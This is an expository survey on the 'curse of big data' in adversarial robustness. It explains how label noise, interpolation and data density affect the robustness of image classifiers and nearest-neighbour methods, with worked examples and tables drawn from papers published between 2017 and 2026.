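# Whether more training data can make neural networks less robust: the "curse of big data" argument and its evidence

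## Robustness, smoothness and fitting noisy data

A neural network classifier learns from labelled examples to assign inputs, such as photographs, to classes. It is robust if its answer stays the same when someone alters the input by an amount too small for a person to notice. Many accurate classifiers are not robust. Since about 2017 researchers have asked whether more training data makes them more so, and the results appear to conflict. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) proved for a simple model of the data that learning a robust classifier can take far more examples than learning an accurate one. Later experiments mostly agree that more data helps. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (Prach and Lampert, 2024) identified the amount of training data as the main factor in robust performance on small image collections.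 *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) found across 36 vision models that ten times more data cut the success rate of attacks by 3.2% on average. However, *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (Wu, Huang and Zhang, 2023) proved that any function which fits noisy data too closely must become less smooth as the data grow, at a rate of at least n^(1/d) for n examples with d input coordinates. Wu, Huang and Zhang called this the "curse of big data".

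Both findings can be true because Schmidt and colleagues counted the examples a learner needs to do well on new inputs, while Wu and colleagues studied functions that already fit imperfect labels. Whether the curse affects a real network therefore depends on how closely the network fits its labels and how close together the training inputs are.

### Accuracy under attack

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that a model gets it wrong. The perturbation budget, ρ, is the largest change the attacker may make. Its meaning depends on the norm, the rule for measuring the size of a change. The Euclidean norm combines the changes in all coordinates into a straight-line distance, while the maximum norm is the largest change in any one coordinate. For CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs, *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*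 (Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues, 2020) gives 0.031 in the maximum norm as the typical budget. With pixel values from 0 to 1, that is about 8 steps on the usual 255-step brightness scale.

Random noise is a much weaker test than adversarial changes of the same size. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) point out in *Lipschitz Thinking* that adversarial changes take little computation to find but rarely occur by chance unless they are large. For this reason, researchers report two figures. Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test inputs that the model classifies correctly, and robust accuracy is the share that it classifies correctly under every change within the budget. The two figures are equal at a budget of zero, and robust accuracy can fall but not rise as the budget grows.

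Computing robust accuracy exactly is intractable for networks of useful size, so researchers estimate it in two ways. One is to run strong attacks and count the inputs that the network still classifies correctly. This gives an upper bound, because a better attack might succeed where these failed. The other is to compute a certificate for each input, which is a distance within which the network's answer provably cannot change. Counting only correct answers with large enough certificates gives a lower bound, which may be well below the true robust accuracy.

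Theorists often measure robustness as a probability rather than a count over a test set. *A Law of Adversarial Risk, Interpolation, and Label Noise* (Paleka and Sanyal, 2022) defines adversarial risk as the probability that a random input has a point within the perturbation budget that the classifier assigns to the wrong class. A class is wrong if it differs from the input's true class, even if it matches a mistaken recorded label. When all the test labels are correct, adversarial risk equals one minus the expected robust accuracy.

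### Smoothness and the margin

The Lipschitz constant of a function is the largest ratio of output change to input change. A function f has a Lipschitz constant of at most L if

|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ L · ‖x − x′‖

for every pair of inputs x and x′. For a function of one variable this is a limit on the steepness of its graph. A classifier's final answer jumps from one class to another and so has no finite Lipschitz constant, but the numerical score behind the answer does, and it is the score that researchers mean when they describe a classifier as smooth.

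A small Lipschitz constant L protects a classifier's answer against small changes in the input. Suppose a two-class classifier computes a score f(x) and answers with its sign. Let the margin m be the score's distance from zero at some input. To change the answer, an attacker has to move the score by at least m. A change of size s in the input moves the score by at most L·s, so s must be at least m/L. With a score of 0.6 and a Lipschitz constant of 3, for example, no change smaller than 0.2 can flip the answer.

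With more than two classes, the margin is the gap between the highest score and the runner-up. Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2018) used this relation in *Lipschitz-Margin Training* to certify large networks with little computation. In the Euclidean norm, the safe distance becomes m/(√2·L), because a single change to the input can lower the highest score and raise the runner-up at the same time. The certificate guarantees only that the prediction stays the same, so an input misclassified with high confidence keeps its wrong label throughout the safe region.

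Robustness depends on the ratio m/L rather than on L alone, since doubling every score doubles both m and L and leaves the classifier as robust as before. (When a function has to reproduce labels of −1 and 1, the labels fix the scale, so L can be used alone.) A small L with a decent margin proves robustness, but a large L does not prove fragility, because the Lipschitz constant measures the steepest slope anywhere, which may occur far from any real input. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, note that a function can fit its training data with an exponentially small average squared slope, even when its largest slope must be large. Yang and colleagues therefore use a local version of the constant, which counts only slopes within a given radius of an input.

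### Label noise and memorisation

Label noise is the part of the labels that the input does not determine. It includes mislabelled examples and ambiguous inputs, to which careful people would give different labels. Wu and colleagues cite an estimate that about 3.3% of the data in the most-cited datasets is inaccurate or mislabelled. The usual measure of label noise is the noise level σ², the variance of the label y given the input x, averaged over inputs. For labels of −1 and 1 that flip at random with probability η, σ² equals 4η(1 − η), so a 3.3% flip rate would give a noise level of about 0.13.

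Interpolation means fitting every training label exactly, noise included. The theorems about smoothness need less than that. They concern functions that fit the data below the noise level, meaning that

(1/n) Σ (yᵢ − f(xᵢ))² ≤ σ² − ε

for some ε greater than zero. The threshold is a natural one. On fresh data no function can achieve an expected squared error below σ², a fact that More, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Does Order Matter*, use to show that such a fit must leave a gap between training and test error. Apart from chance fluctuations, which shrink as n grows, a training error below σ² can only come from memorising some of the accidents in the particular labels at hand. Robust interpolation is the feat of doing this with a Lipschitz constant that stays small.

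### Eleven points on a line

In the simplest example, n inputs are evenly spaced from 0 to 1, so neighbours are 1/(n − 1) apart. Suppose first that each point's label is its own position, y = x. The line f(x) = x has slope 1 and passes through every point, however large n is.

If a coin toss decides each label, −1 or 1, some pair of neighbours will almost certainly have opposite labels. For 11 points, the chance that all the labels agree is 1 in 1,024. Between two neighbours with opposite labels, an interpolating function must rise or fall by 2 over a distance of 1/(n − 1), so its slope must reach at least 2(n − 1), which is 20 for 11 points and 200 for 101. Even spacing is the most favourable case, because any other arrangement puts some pair of neighbours closer together. The safe distance at a training point, where the score is 1 or −1, is half the gap to the neighbour, so it shrinks from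 1/20 to 1/200.

Fitting only part of the noise lowers the slope, but the slope still grows with the number of points, n. A function that reaches a tenth of the way from zero to each label has a squared error of 0.81, against a noise level of 1, and a slope of 0.2(n − 1). That is a tenth of the interpolating function's slope, so with about ten times as many points, the partial fit is as steep as the function that interpolates the original points.

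When labels are pure coin tosses, there is nothing to learn, so a case with less noise is more informative. Suppose the true label is 1 everywhere, each recorded label is flipped to −1 with probability 10%, and the attacker has a budget of 0.01. A classifier that interpolates the data outputs −1 at every flipped training point, so the attacker succeeds wherever such a point is within reach. With 101 training points, a typical input has two within 0.01, and the chance that at least one is flipped is 19%. With 1,001 points, twenty are within reach and the chance is about 88%. The adversarial risk more than quadruples even though the noise rate and budget stay the same. This calculation doesn't depend on the classifier's slope, so it applies to any classifier that reproduces the recorded labels, however it behaves between them.

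### Crowding in many dimensions

Points crowd together quickly on a line but very slowly in a space with many coordinates. The covering number, which is the fewest balls of a given radius needed to cover a set, makes this difference precise. Paleka and Sanyal note that for a d-dimensional cube with sides of length 1, the covering number for balls of radius ρ in the maximum norm grows like (1/ρ)^d. If there are more points than balls, two points must share a ball and so lie within 2ρ of each other. Setting the number of points, n, equal to (1/ρ)^d and solving for ρ gives a spacing of about n^(−1/d).

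By this estimate, a million points are about 0.001 apart in two dimensions, 0.25 apart in ten and 0.87 apart in a hundred. Halving the spacing takes twice the data on a line and 1,024 times the data in ten dimensions. If neighbours at this spacing have labels of −1 and 1, the slope between them is about 2n^(1/d), which explains the rate found by Wu and colleagues. The relevant d may be the data's intrinsic dimension, the number of directions in which the data vary, rather than the number of pixels. *Explaining Neural Scaling Laws* (2021) gives the same n^(−1/d) rule for the distance from a new input to the nearest training point, where d is the dimension of the surface on which the data lie. This intrinsic dimension is often far below the number of coordinates, and much of the dispute over real datasets is about how large it is.

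A smooth function can fit conflicting labels as long as the points are far apart. Bubeck and Sellke consider points scattered uniformly over a high-dimensional sphere of radius 1. If the number of points n grows only as a power of the dimension d, all pairs are very likely to be at least a distance of 1 apart. A function with a Lipschitz constant that does not grow with n or d can then fit any labels.

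### What crowding does to clean data

Crowding by itself is equally harmless. The reason is a classical result, the Lipschitz extension theorem, which McShane (1934), in *Extension of range of functions*, and Hassler Whitney published in the same year. Suppose that the labels at a set of points never differ by more than L times the distance between the points. Then some function on the whole space passes through all of them with a Lipschitz constant of at most L. *Asymptotic and nonlinear geometries of Banach spaces and their interactions* (2025) gives the explicit formula, which for a finite dataset reads

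F(x) = minᵢ ( yᵢ + L · ‖x − xᵢ‖ ).

Each term is an upward-opening cone of slope L with its tip at a data point, and the minimum of these cones is nowhere steeper than L. At the data point xⱼ, the cone with its tip there has height yⱼ. Every other cone is at least that high at xⱼ, because yᵢ and yⱼ differ by at most L times the distance between xᵢ and xⱼ. The function therefore fits every label exactly.

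The smallest Lipschitz constant an interpolating function can have is therefore exactly the largest ratio of label difference to distance over all pairs of training points. Adding an example adds pairs, so this number can't fall as the dataset grows. It is at most L if the labels come without noise from a function with Lipschitz constant L, but it has no such limit if the labels are random.

"Clean" data here must mean noise-free samples of a smooth function, which correct class labels may not be. If every point left of 0.5 has the label −1 and every point to the right has the label 1, all the labels are correct, but the two points on either side of the boundary still force the fitted function to have a slope of 2(n − 1) between them. This reduces robustness only near the boundary, where a small change in the input can also change the correct label. The problem disappears when the classes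 are well separated. Yang and colleagues proved that when any two inputs from different classes are at least 2r apart, there is a perfectly accurate classifier that withstands all changes smaller than r. For two classes, its score is the input's distance to the negative class minus its distance to the positive class, all divided by 2r. That score has a slope of at most 1/r and a margin of at least 1 on the data, so the m/L rule gives a safe distance of r, regardless of sample size.

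A smooth function can also be learned from densely packed points with noisy labels, provided that it does not fit the noise. Hong, Ghoukasian and Kratsios (2026), in *A Closed-Form Formula for Consistent Lipschitz Regression on Metric Spaces*, contrast two ways of using the same data. Interpolating labels of −1 and 1 requires a Lipschitz constant of at least 2 divided by the smallest distance between points with opposite labels, which diverges as n grows. Their own method sets aside part of the sample, averages its labels around each remaining point so that the noise largely cancels, and then applies a version of the extension formula with a fixed L. The result is never steeper than L, and its largest error shrinks as data accumulate. In the example with 10% of labels flipped, the local averages settle near 0.8, well above zero everywhere, and become more reliable as points are added.

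## First results on data and robustness, 2017–2018

The first theorems on how the amount of training data affects robustness appeared within about a year of one another and supported opposite conclusions. The earliest were about nearest-neighbour classifiers. In *Analyzing the Robustness of Nearest Neighbors to Adversarial Examples*, first released in 2017, Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri (2018) reasoned that a classifier may be fragile because the data would make it so even in unlimited supply, because there are too few training examples, or because the training algorithm uses them poorly. They found that the algorithm mattered most for nearest neighbours.

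### Nearest neighbours with a fixed number of votes

A k-nearest-neighbour classifier labels a new input by a majority vote among the k closest training examples. With k = 1 it copies the label of the closest example, so it interpolates the training data. Wang and colleagues measured its robustness at an input by the robustness radius, the distance to the nearest point that the classifier labels differently. They compared the k-nearest-neighbour classifier with the Bayes optimal classifier, which always picks the more likely label under the true label probabilities.

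Their negative result holds for any fixed k. If the inputs have a probability density, the probability of each label varies continuously with the input, and neither label is certain at an input x, then the robustness radius at x shrinks to zero as n grows. Even slight uncertainty is enough, such as a 1% rate of random mislabelling everywhere.

The proof uses many small, non-overlapping balls close to x, each containing at least k training points. The votes at the centres of these balls use different training points, so their outcomes are independent. At each centre, there is some fixed chance that all k labels are 1 and some fixed chance that all are 0. With enough balls, both outcomes will almost certainly occur somewhere. Whatever label the classifier assigns to x, it then assigns a different label to some point nearby.

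A larger k delays this but does not prevent it. If noise flips 10% of the labels, a single neighbour is wrong 10% of the time, and 29 separate groups give a 95% chance of at least one wrong vote. A majority of three is wrong 2.8% of the time, so the same chance requires 106 groups, and a majority of eleven requires about 10,000. But the number of groups that fit within a given distance of x grows in proportion to n, so for any fixed k there will eventually be enough.

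Clean accuracy drops only slightly. With 10% of labels flipped everywhere, the single-neighbour rule agrees with about 82% of fresh noisy labels in the limit of large n, against 90% for the Bayes optimal classifier, but its robust accuracy falls to zero at every fixed perturbation budget. Wang and colleagues also proved that a fixed k is robust with enough data where the labels are certain and away from the boundary between classes, so here too crowding does no harm without noisy labels.

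### Why averaging over many neighbours helps

The outcome changes if k grows with the dataset. Wang and colleagues proved that with k of order √(dn log n) or more, the robustness radius approaches that of the Bayes optimal classifier. If this best possible classifier is robust, more data helps nearest neighbours become robust too.

To be robust at x, a classifier must answer correctly at every point within the attacker's reach, so all the votes in that region must be correct. Wang and colleagues relied on a general fact about random samples. The share of the whole sample that lies inside a ball and has the label 1 differs from its expected value by at most about √(d log n / n), for all balls at once. A ball with k training points contains a share k/n of the sample. If the probability of the more likely label exceeds one half by Δ, that label leads by roughly Δk/n. When k exceeds √(dn log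 n)/Δ, this lead is larger than the sampling error, so every vote in the region is correct.

This k is often impractically large. For 2,000 points in two dimensions, √(dn log n) is about 174. For 2,000 images with 784 pixels each, it is about 3,450, which is more than the number of images. Wang and colleagues said that such values were too high to use and left open whether robustness required them.

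It does not, at least for a closely related goal. Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri (2021), in *Consistent Non-Parametric Methods for Maximizing Robustness*, asked when a method approaches the most robust classifier that still has the best possible accuracy. For nearest neighbours, any k that grows faster than log n is enough, provided that k/n shrinks to zero so that the neighbours stay close. They also showed that k of order log n can fail, even when inputs are spread evenly from 0 to 1 and the probability of label 1 equals the input. The logarithm appears because the chance of a wrong vote falls exponentially with k, while the number of votes that might go wrong, given by the count of groups above, grows only about as fast as n.

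### Deleting conflicting examples

Wang and colleagues proposed making the single-neighbour classifier more robust by deleting some of its training examples. The classifier is robust when examples with opposite labels are far apart and test inputs lie close to training examples. Most datasets contain close pairs with opposite labels, so the method deletes examples until no two with opposite labels are within a chosen distance r of each other. An input that is identical to a remaining example can then move by at least r/2 before an example with the opposite label becomes the closest.

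To choose which examples to delete, the algorithm first takes a vote among many neighbours of each training example. It protects an example if its own label agrees with a clear majority and every other training example within r has the same clear majority. It then deletes as few of the unprotected examples as it can. Simply keeping the largest set without conflicts would be unstable, because small changes in the data can produce a very different set. With the settings in the experiments, a training set of 2,000 requires a vote among about 157 neighbours, and more than 95% of them must agree. The final classifier uses only one neighbour, but the vote has already removed most of the noise.

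The experiments used three small datasets. The first was an artificial two-dimensional problem with 2,000 training points. The second had 500 training examples, and the task was to predict from seven physical measurements whether an abalone was older than 10.5 years. The third task was to distinguish 1s from 7s in MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, using 1,000 training images of each. When the attacker knew the classifier and its training data, the cleaned classifier beat ordinary nearest neighbours and versions trained on attacked examples at every attack size on the first two datasets. On the digits, it was slightly less accurate under small attacks and more accurate under large ones. This agrees with the theory, since 2,000 points fill a plane densely but are very sparse in 784 dimensions. In 2019, *Robustness for Non-Parametric Classification* turned the idea into a general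 method called adversarial pruning, which deletes conflicting examples before training any local classifier of this kind.

### Errors that are everywhere but rare

A single-neighbour classifier does not predict very well on noisy data, but Belkin, Hsu and Mitra (2018), in *Overfitting or perfect fitting?*, ruled out poor accuracy as the explanation for its fragility. To understand why models that fit noisy data exactly can still predict well, they constructed interpolating methods whose errors on new data become as small as possible.

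One of their methods averages the labels of the k nearest training points, with each point's weight rising without limit as the input approaches it. The weight can be t^(−δ), for example, where t is the distance to the training point divided by the distance to neighbour number k + 1. At a training point the weight is infinite, so the classifier reproduces the recorded label exactly. A short distance away, the other neighbours together outweigh that point. Belkin and colleagues proved that if the label probabilities vary smoothly and δ is less than d/2, the average squared error can shrink at the best rate that any method can guarantee.

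Each mislabelled training point still has a small region around it, which Belkin and colleagues call a basin, where the classifier gives the wrong answer. As the training set grows, the total probability of the basins goes to zero, but they also become dense. This means that for any distance, however small, a large enough training set will very likely leave every input within that distance of an error.

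The proof covers the space of inputs with finitely many small balls. Every training point has some chance of being mislabelled, so as the training set grows, every ball eventually contains a mislabelled point. An interpolating classifier is wrong at that point because it fits every training label, including the wrong ones.

The earlier example of 1,001 points on a line with 10% of the labels flipped shows how much the two measures can differ. Suppose the classifier averages over 100 neighbours with δ = 0.4. If the other labels are close to their average, a flipped point outweighs its neighbours only within about 0.00025 times the spacing between neighbouring points. These basins together cover about 0.005% of the line, so a random input almost never lands in one. But about 88% of inputs have a flipped training point within 0.01, so an attacker who can move an input that far can usually reach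 a basin.

Belkin and colleagues suggested that this might explain why random noise rarely fools neural networks while a directed search for errors usually succeeds. They conjectured that the weakness may be common to interpolating methods, and cited evidence from Wang and colleagues that local methods that do not interpolate can be robust. An older interpolating method, which weights all the training points instead of only the nearest, gives wrong answers infinitely many times at any fixed input as the dataset grows, even when the true function is constant.

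The theorem does not specify how large n must be. The required n depends on the covering number, so it can be enormous in high dimensions. Paleka and Sanyal, among others, later replaced this asymptotic result with explicit sample sizes. The theorem also does not show that mislabelled points cause the adversarial examples found in practice. *Fit without fear* (2021), a later survey of interpolation, notes that other explanations exist and that several effects probably combine.

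For regression, where the task is to predict a number, there is now an exact account of what interpolation costs. Peng and Yang (2026), in *On damage of interpolation to adversarial robustness in regression*, considered the largest squared error that an attacker can cause within a budget ρ, averaged over inputs. If the true function has a bounded slope and the noise is normally distributed, the best worst-case guarantee for any interpolating method is, up to constant factors,

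ρ² + n^(−2/(2+d)) + M,

where M is the average, over inputs, of the largest squared label error among the training points within the attacker's reach. The first two terms are the best guarantee available to any method, interpolating or not. M is the price of interpolation. With noise of variance σ² and m points within reach, M grows roughly like 2σ² log m, and m is proportional to n. More data therefore gives the attacker a larger selection of bad labels, which Peng and Yang call the "curse of sample size". When points lie so far apart that few inputs have any training point within reach, M is close to zero.

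### A task that needs more data

Schmidt and colleagues used adversarial training on MNIST and CIFAR-10, replacing each training input with an attacked version so that the network learns to resist the attack. On MNIST, robust accuracy reached about 90%, with little difference between training and test images. On CIFAR-10, the network fitted the training images even under attack, but its robust accuracy on test images was only 47%, about 50 percentage points lower than on the training images. Memorised noise was not the obvious cause of this gap. The network's clean accuracy was about 87%.

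To find out whether a lack of data could cause such a gap, they studied a classification problem simple enough to analyse exactly. The label y is −1 or 1 with equal probability, and the input is y·θ plus independent normal noise in each of the d coordinates. The vector θ, which the learner doesn't know, is the centre of the positive class, and −θ is the centre of the negative class. The length of θ is √d, so a typical coordinate has size 1. The noise in each coordinate has standard deviation s, which can be as large as a constant times d^(1/4). When d is large, noise this large hides the class almost completely in any one coordinate.

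Even so, one training example is enough for high clean accuracy. The learner multiplies the example by its label, uses the result as the weight vector w, and classifies a new input x by the sign of w·x. Each coordinate contributes a little evidence for the correct class and a lot of noise. The evidence always has the same sign, so it adds up in proportion to d, while the noise largely cancels.

An attacker who can change each coordinate by up to ρ faces no such cancellation. The best attack moves every coordinate against the sign of its weight, which shifts the score by ρ times the sum of the absolute weights. With one training example, each weight is mostly noise, but the attacker can still exploit it. Averaging over n examples reduces this noise by a factor of √n, so the attacker has less to exploit.

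The following figures illustrate this for d = 10,000, where each coordinate of θ is 1 or −1, the noise has a standard deviation of 5, and the budget is 0.5. A positive score means a correct answer.

| Training examples | Average score without attack | Largest shift by the attacker | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 20,300 | over 99.9% | under 0.1% |
| 5 | 10,000 | 9,800 | over 99.9% | about 56% |
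| 25 | 10,000 | 5,800 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

Clean accuracy does not distinguish these three classifiers. Schmidt and colleagues proved more generally that when s is at most d^(1/4)/32 and the budget is between d^(−1/4)/4 and 1/4, the averaged rule very likely has a robust error of at most 1% once n reaches 64ρ²√d. For smaller budgets, a single example is enough. At a fixed budget, the number of examples that guarantees robustness grows with the square root of the dimension, while the number needed for clean accuracy stays at one.

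### Why no algorithm can do better

Schmidt and colleagues proved a lower bound for every possible learning algorithm, whatever its form or computing power, which rules out the possibility that the averaged rule simply uses data inefficiently. Suppose each coordinate of θ is drawn at random from a standard normal distribution, and s equals a constant times d^(1/4). If n is smaller than a constant times ρ²√d / log d, the expected robust error is at least (1 − 1/d)/2, which is nearly the error of random guessing.

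After n training examples, the best estimate of θ is a vector m, the average of the label-corrected examples shrunk towards zero. Given only these data, new positive inputs follow a normal distribution centred at m, and new negative inputs follow the same distribution centred at −m. The attacker subtracts m from every positive input and adds m to every negative one. Both classes then have the same distribution, centred at zero, so no classifier learned from these data can tell them apart.

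The attack is within budget if no coordinate of m is larger than ρ. With few examples, the shrinkage is strong, so m is small. Each coordinate has a standard deviation of √(n/(s² + n)), and the largest of d such coordinates is about √(2 log d) times that. Solving for n gives the bound. The attacker needs only the training data, not the classifier, and applies the same change to every positive input and the opposite change to every negative one. Schmidt and colleagues pointed out that this reproduces a familiar property of adversarial examples, which often fool networks other than the one they were made for.

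The lower bound matches the upper bound except for a factor of log d, so the √d growth is real. The constants in the proofs are very conservative, however. At the highest noise level for which the proofs guarantee 1% clean error from one example, and with a budget of 1/4, the explicit lower bound exceeds one example only when d is above about 100 billion. The theorem therefore shows how the number of examples required grows with d, but gives little indication of how many photographs a real network needs. *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport* (2019) later determined the exact lowest error for this kind of problem at each n, and *Sharp Statistical Guarantees for Adversarially Robust Gaussian Classification* (2020) gave tight bounds for other norms.

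Schmidt and colleagues gave two reasons the result might not apply to real images. Real images could have much less noise relative to the signal than in the model. An algorithm could also use prior knowledge about θ, since the bound applies to methods that must work for most values of θ, not to one suited to the values that occur in practice.

### A task where one step removes the gap

High robust accuracy on MNIST suggested that robustness is easier to learn on some data. Most MNIST pixels are nearly black or nearly white, so Schmidt and colleagues analysed a second problem in which every coordinate is −1 or 1. The positive class has a typical pattern θ, and the negative class has its opposite. Each coordinate of an input matches its class pattern with probability 1/2 + τ, where τ is at least a constant times d^(−1/4).

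One example again suffices for clean accuracy. With 10,000 coordinates and τ = 0.1, a rule that uses a single example as its weights has a score that averages 400, with a standard deviation of about 100. But the rule is very fragile, because a change of 0.04 in every coordinate cancels the average score. More data helps only up to a point, since even with θ itself as the weights, the average score is 2,000 and a change of 0.2 in every coordinate cancels it. Schmidt and colleagues proved that for linear classifiers, which take the sign of a weighted sum, the number of examples needed for robustness again grows roughly as √d at budgets comparable to τ. For budgets above 3τ, no linear classifier has a robust error below 1/6, regardless of n.

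This changes if the learner adds a non-linear step before classifying, replacing every positive coordinate with 1 and every negative one with −1. An attacker whose budget is below 1 cannot change the sign of any coordinate, so this step restores the original input exactly. The rule learned from one example then keeps its low error under attack. Two problems that are equally easy without an attacker can therefore need very different amounts of data when there is one, and the right kind of model can reduce the number of examples needed.

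### Learning curves on real images

Schmidt and colleagues then measured how robust accuracy changes with the size of the training set. They drew class-balanced subsets of MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a collection of more than 600,000 photographs of house-number digits. The subsets started at around 1,000 images, and each larger one contained the smaller ones. They trained networks with several perturbation budgets and tested each network against an attack that takes 20 small steps, each in the direction that most increases the network's error.

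The largest test changes were 0.3 on MNIST, where pixel values run from 0 to 1, and 8 out of 255 brightness steps on CIFAR-10 and 4 on SVHN. For each subset size and test budget, they reported the best result over all training budgets and network sizes. On all three datasets, networks needed significantly more images to reach a given accuracy under attack than without one. On SVHN, which was large enough to show where the curves level off, clean accuracy stopped improving well before robust accuracy did. Ordinary training usually gave the best clean accuracy, while training with the largest budget gave the best robust accuracy in almost all cases.

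They also tested the prediction about binary data by replacing the first layer of the MNIST network with a fixed thresholding layer. The network then needed significantly fewer images to become robust. With no other change to the network or its training, thresholding came close to the best results of the time against changes of up to 0.1. Thresholding made no significant difference on CIFAR-10, whose pixels take many intermediate values.

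The figures date from 2018, when the best published robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 47% and no known method exceeded 50% even against mild attacks. They were measured using attacks, so they are upper bounds on robust accuracy. Schmidt and colleagues suggested that CIFAR-10 might be too small to train a standard network robustly. Other researchers soon turned to unlabelled images for more examples, as in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data* (2019), and later to generated images.

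### How the results fit together

The theorems are compatible because they describe different learners on different data. In Schmidt and colleagues' problem with normal noise, the noise is in the inputs and the labels are almost perfectly reliable. In the example with 10,000 coordinates, the odds in favour of the correct label are about e^800 to 1 for a typical input. The learner also only has to estimate the direction of θ, and every example improves the estimate.

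Wrong labels would not change this result much. If 10% of the labels in that example were flipped, the average would settle near 0.8θ instead of θ, which is still the right direction, and the learner would need about 40 examples instead of 25 for the same precision. With a few hundred examples, the learned rule would correctly classify the mislabelled examples in its own training set, whereas an interpolating classifier must fit their wrong labels. On the same noisy data, nearest-neighbour classifiers lose robustness as examples accumulate if k is fixed, but gain it if k grows fast enough.

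The results also concern different amounts of data. Schmidt and colleagues let the dimension d grow and required about √d examples, which is 55 for a CIFAR-10 image with 3,072 coordinates, ignoring constants. Belkin and colleagues kept the dimension fixed and increased the number of examples n until every input had mislabelled points close to it. If images filled all 3,072 dimensions evenly, covering the space with balls of radius 0.1 would take on the order of 10^3,072 balls. A dataset could therefore have far more than 55 examples and still have far fewer than 10^3,072, although the number of balls would be much smaller if the images had a low intrinsic dimension.

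The CIFAR-10 network in Schmidt and colleagues' experiment partly resembles both kinds of learner. It found rules that worked for most new images, with a clean accuracy of 87%. It also fitted its entire training set, including any wrong labels, even under attack.

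## Simple models in which more data raises error, 2020–2021

Adversarial training usually lowers clean accuracy, which is accuracy on unaltered inputs. In 2020, researchers at Yale University proved that in some very simple problems, a larger dataset makes this loss worse. Schmidt and colleagues had shown that robust models need more examples than ordinary ones, which suggested that more data would make up the loss. The Yale results do not cover robust accuracy.

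### A gap that can widen

Chen, Min and colleagues (2020), in *More Data Can Expand the Generalization Gap*, compared two models trained on the same n examples, one adversarially and one in the ordinary way. They defined the gap as

gₙ = E[ L(robust model) − L(standard model) ],

where L is the expected loss on unaltered test inputs and E averages over training sets. A positive gap is the clean performance that adversarial training gives up.

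The data resemble Schmidt and colleagues' Gaussian problem, with classes centred at μ and −μ and normal noise of standard deviation σ in each coordinate. The model is linear, and its loss is −y⟨w, x⟩. This loss falls without limit as the weights grow in the right direction, so Chen and colleagues capped the size of every weight at W. Each coordinate then trains independently, so following one coordinate with W = 1 is enough.

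Let u be the average of yᵢxᵢ over the training set, which estimates μ with a standard error of σ/√n. Ordinary training maximises u·w, so w is 1 if u is positive and −1 if u is negative. An attacker with budget ρ in the maximum norm can lower every training score by ρ|w|, so adversarial training maximises

u·w − ρ|w|.

If |u| is larger than ρ, the best weight is the same as before. If |u| is smaller than ρ, any non-zero weight loses more to the attacker than it gains, so the best weight is zero. The two models therefore differ only when u falls between −ρ and ρ, and the gap is

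gₙ = μ · [ P(0 < u < ρ) − P(−ρ < u < 0) ].

If ρ is smaller than μ, the gap widens at first and then closes. Extra examples first move u from negative values into the range between 0 and ρ, where only the standard model uses the coordinate. Later they concentrate u around μ, which is outside that range. Chen and colleagues proved that the gap widens at least until n reaches

max{ 3/2, 2 log(1/(1 − ρ/μ)) } · (σ/μ)²,

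and that it shrinks once n exceeds a similar expression, with a constant added to the logarithmic term. For μ = 1 and σ = 2, the formula for gₙ peaks at about 14 examples when ρ is 0.5, 24 when it is 0.9 and 42 when it is 0.99. If ρ is larger than μ, the gap widens with every example and never closes.

The published proof mistakenly sets w to −1 when u is between 0 and ρ, and to 1 when u is between −ρ and 0. Either choice makes u·w − ρ|w| negative, whereas w = 0 makes it zero. The mistake doubles the gap but does not change its shape, so the conclusions about when the gap widens and shrinks still hold.

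Chen and colleagues found the same pattern for binary data, where a coordinate equals yθ with probability (1 + τ)/2 and −yθ otherwise. Its average in the positive class is θτ, which plays the role of μ. The gap oscillates as n grows but stays within order 1/√n of a smooth trend. With θ = 1 and a budget of 0.2, the trend rises indefinitely if τ is 0.2 or less. If τ is 0.21, the theorem guarantees a rise for about the first 130 examples, and if τ is 0.5, for only the first four.

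### Weak, medium and strong attackers

The gap can widen while both models improve, if the standard model improves faster. In *The Curious Case of Adversarially Robust Models*, Min, Chen and Karbasi (2020) used the same data and training objective to study whether the robust model's clean loss can rise with more data. They reported three regimes. With a weak attacker, the loss falls with every added example. With a medium attacker, whose budget is slightly below μ, the loss follows a double descent curve, falling, rising and then falling again. With a strong attacker, whose budget is at least μ, it keeps rising once n is large enough.

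Their proof uses the incorrect formula, and here the mistake changes the result. The clean loss is −μ times the average trained weight. The table gives this loss for μ = 1, σ = 2 and one budget from each regime, calculated first with the published formula and then with the weight that actually maximises the training objective. The best possible loss is −1.

| Budget ρ | Weight used | n = 1 | n = 2 | n = 20 | n = 100 | n = 1,000 |
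|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (weak) | published | −0.36 | −0.47 | −0.76 | −0.99 | −1.00 |
| 0.5 (weak) | correct | −0.37 | −0.49 | −0.87 | −0.99 | −1.00 |
| 0.9 (medium) | published | −0.31 | −0.36 | −0.20 | −0.38 | −0.89 |
| 0.9 (medium) | correct | −0.35 | −0.44 | −0.59 | −0.69 | −0.94 |
| 1.5 (strong) | published | −0.21 | −0.13 | 0.71 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| 1.5 (strong) | correct | −0.30 | −0.32 | −0.13 | −0.01 | 0.00 |

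With a budget of 0.5, u soon settles above the budget, so both versions improve steadily. With a budget of 0.9, the published formula gives the wrong sign if u is between 0 and 0.9 or below −0.9. The chance of this is 34% with one example and 32% with two. It rises to 40% with 20 examples because u is concentrated near 1 but often falls just below 0.9. With 1,000 examples, u is nearly always above 0.9, and the chance drops to 6%.

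With the correct weight, this double descent disappears. The average weight is then P(u > ρ) − P(u < −ρ). Whenever ρ is below μ, more data raises the first probability and lowers the second, so the loss can only fall.

The strong regime still exists after the correction, but it is milder. With a budget of 1.5, u settles near 1, which is too small to justify putting any weight on the coordinate, so the model stops using it. The model's clean loss is lowest at two examples and then rises towards zero.

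Dropping the coordinate is the right response to this attacker, because the attacker can subtract more from the score than the coordinate adds. On attacked test inputs, the same model's loss falls from 0.46 with one training example to 0.07 with 20 and 0.003 with 100. The attacked loss falls as n grows at every budget, so more data makes these models more robust, even where it makes them worse on clean inputs.

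### Counting errors instead of losses

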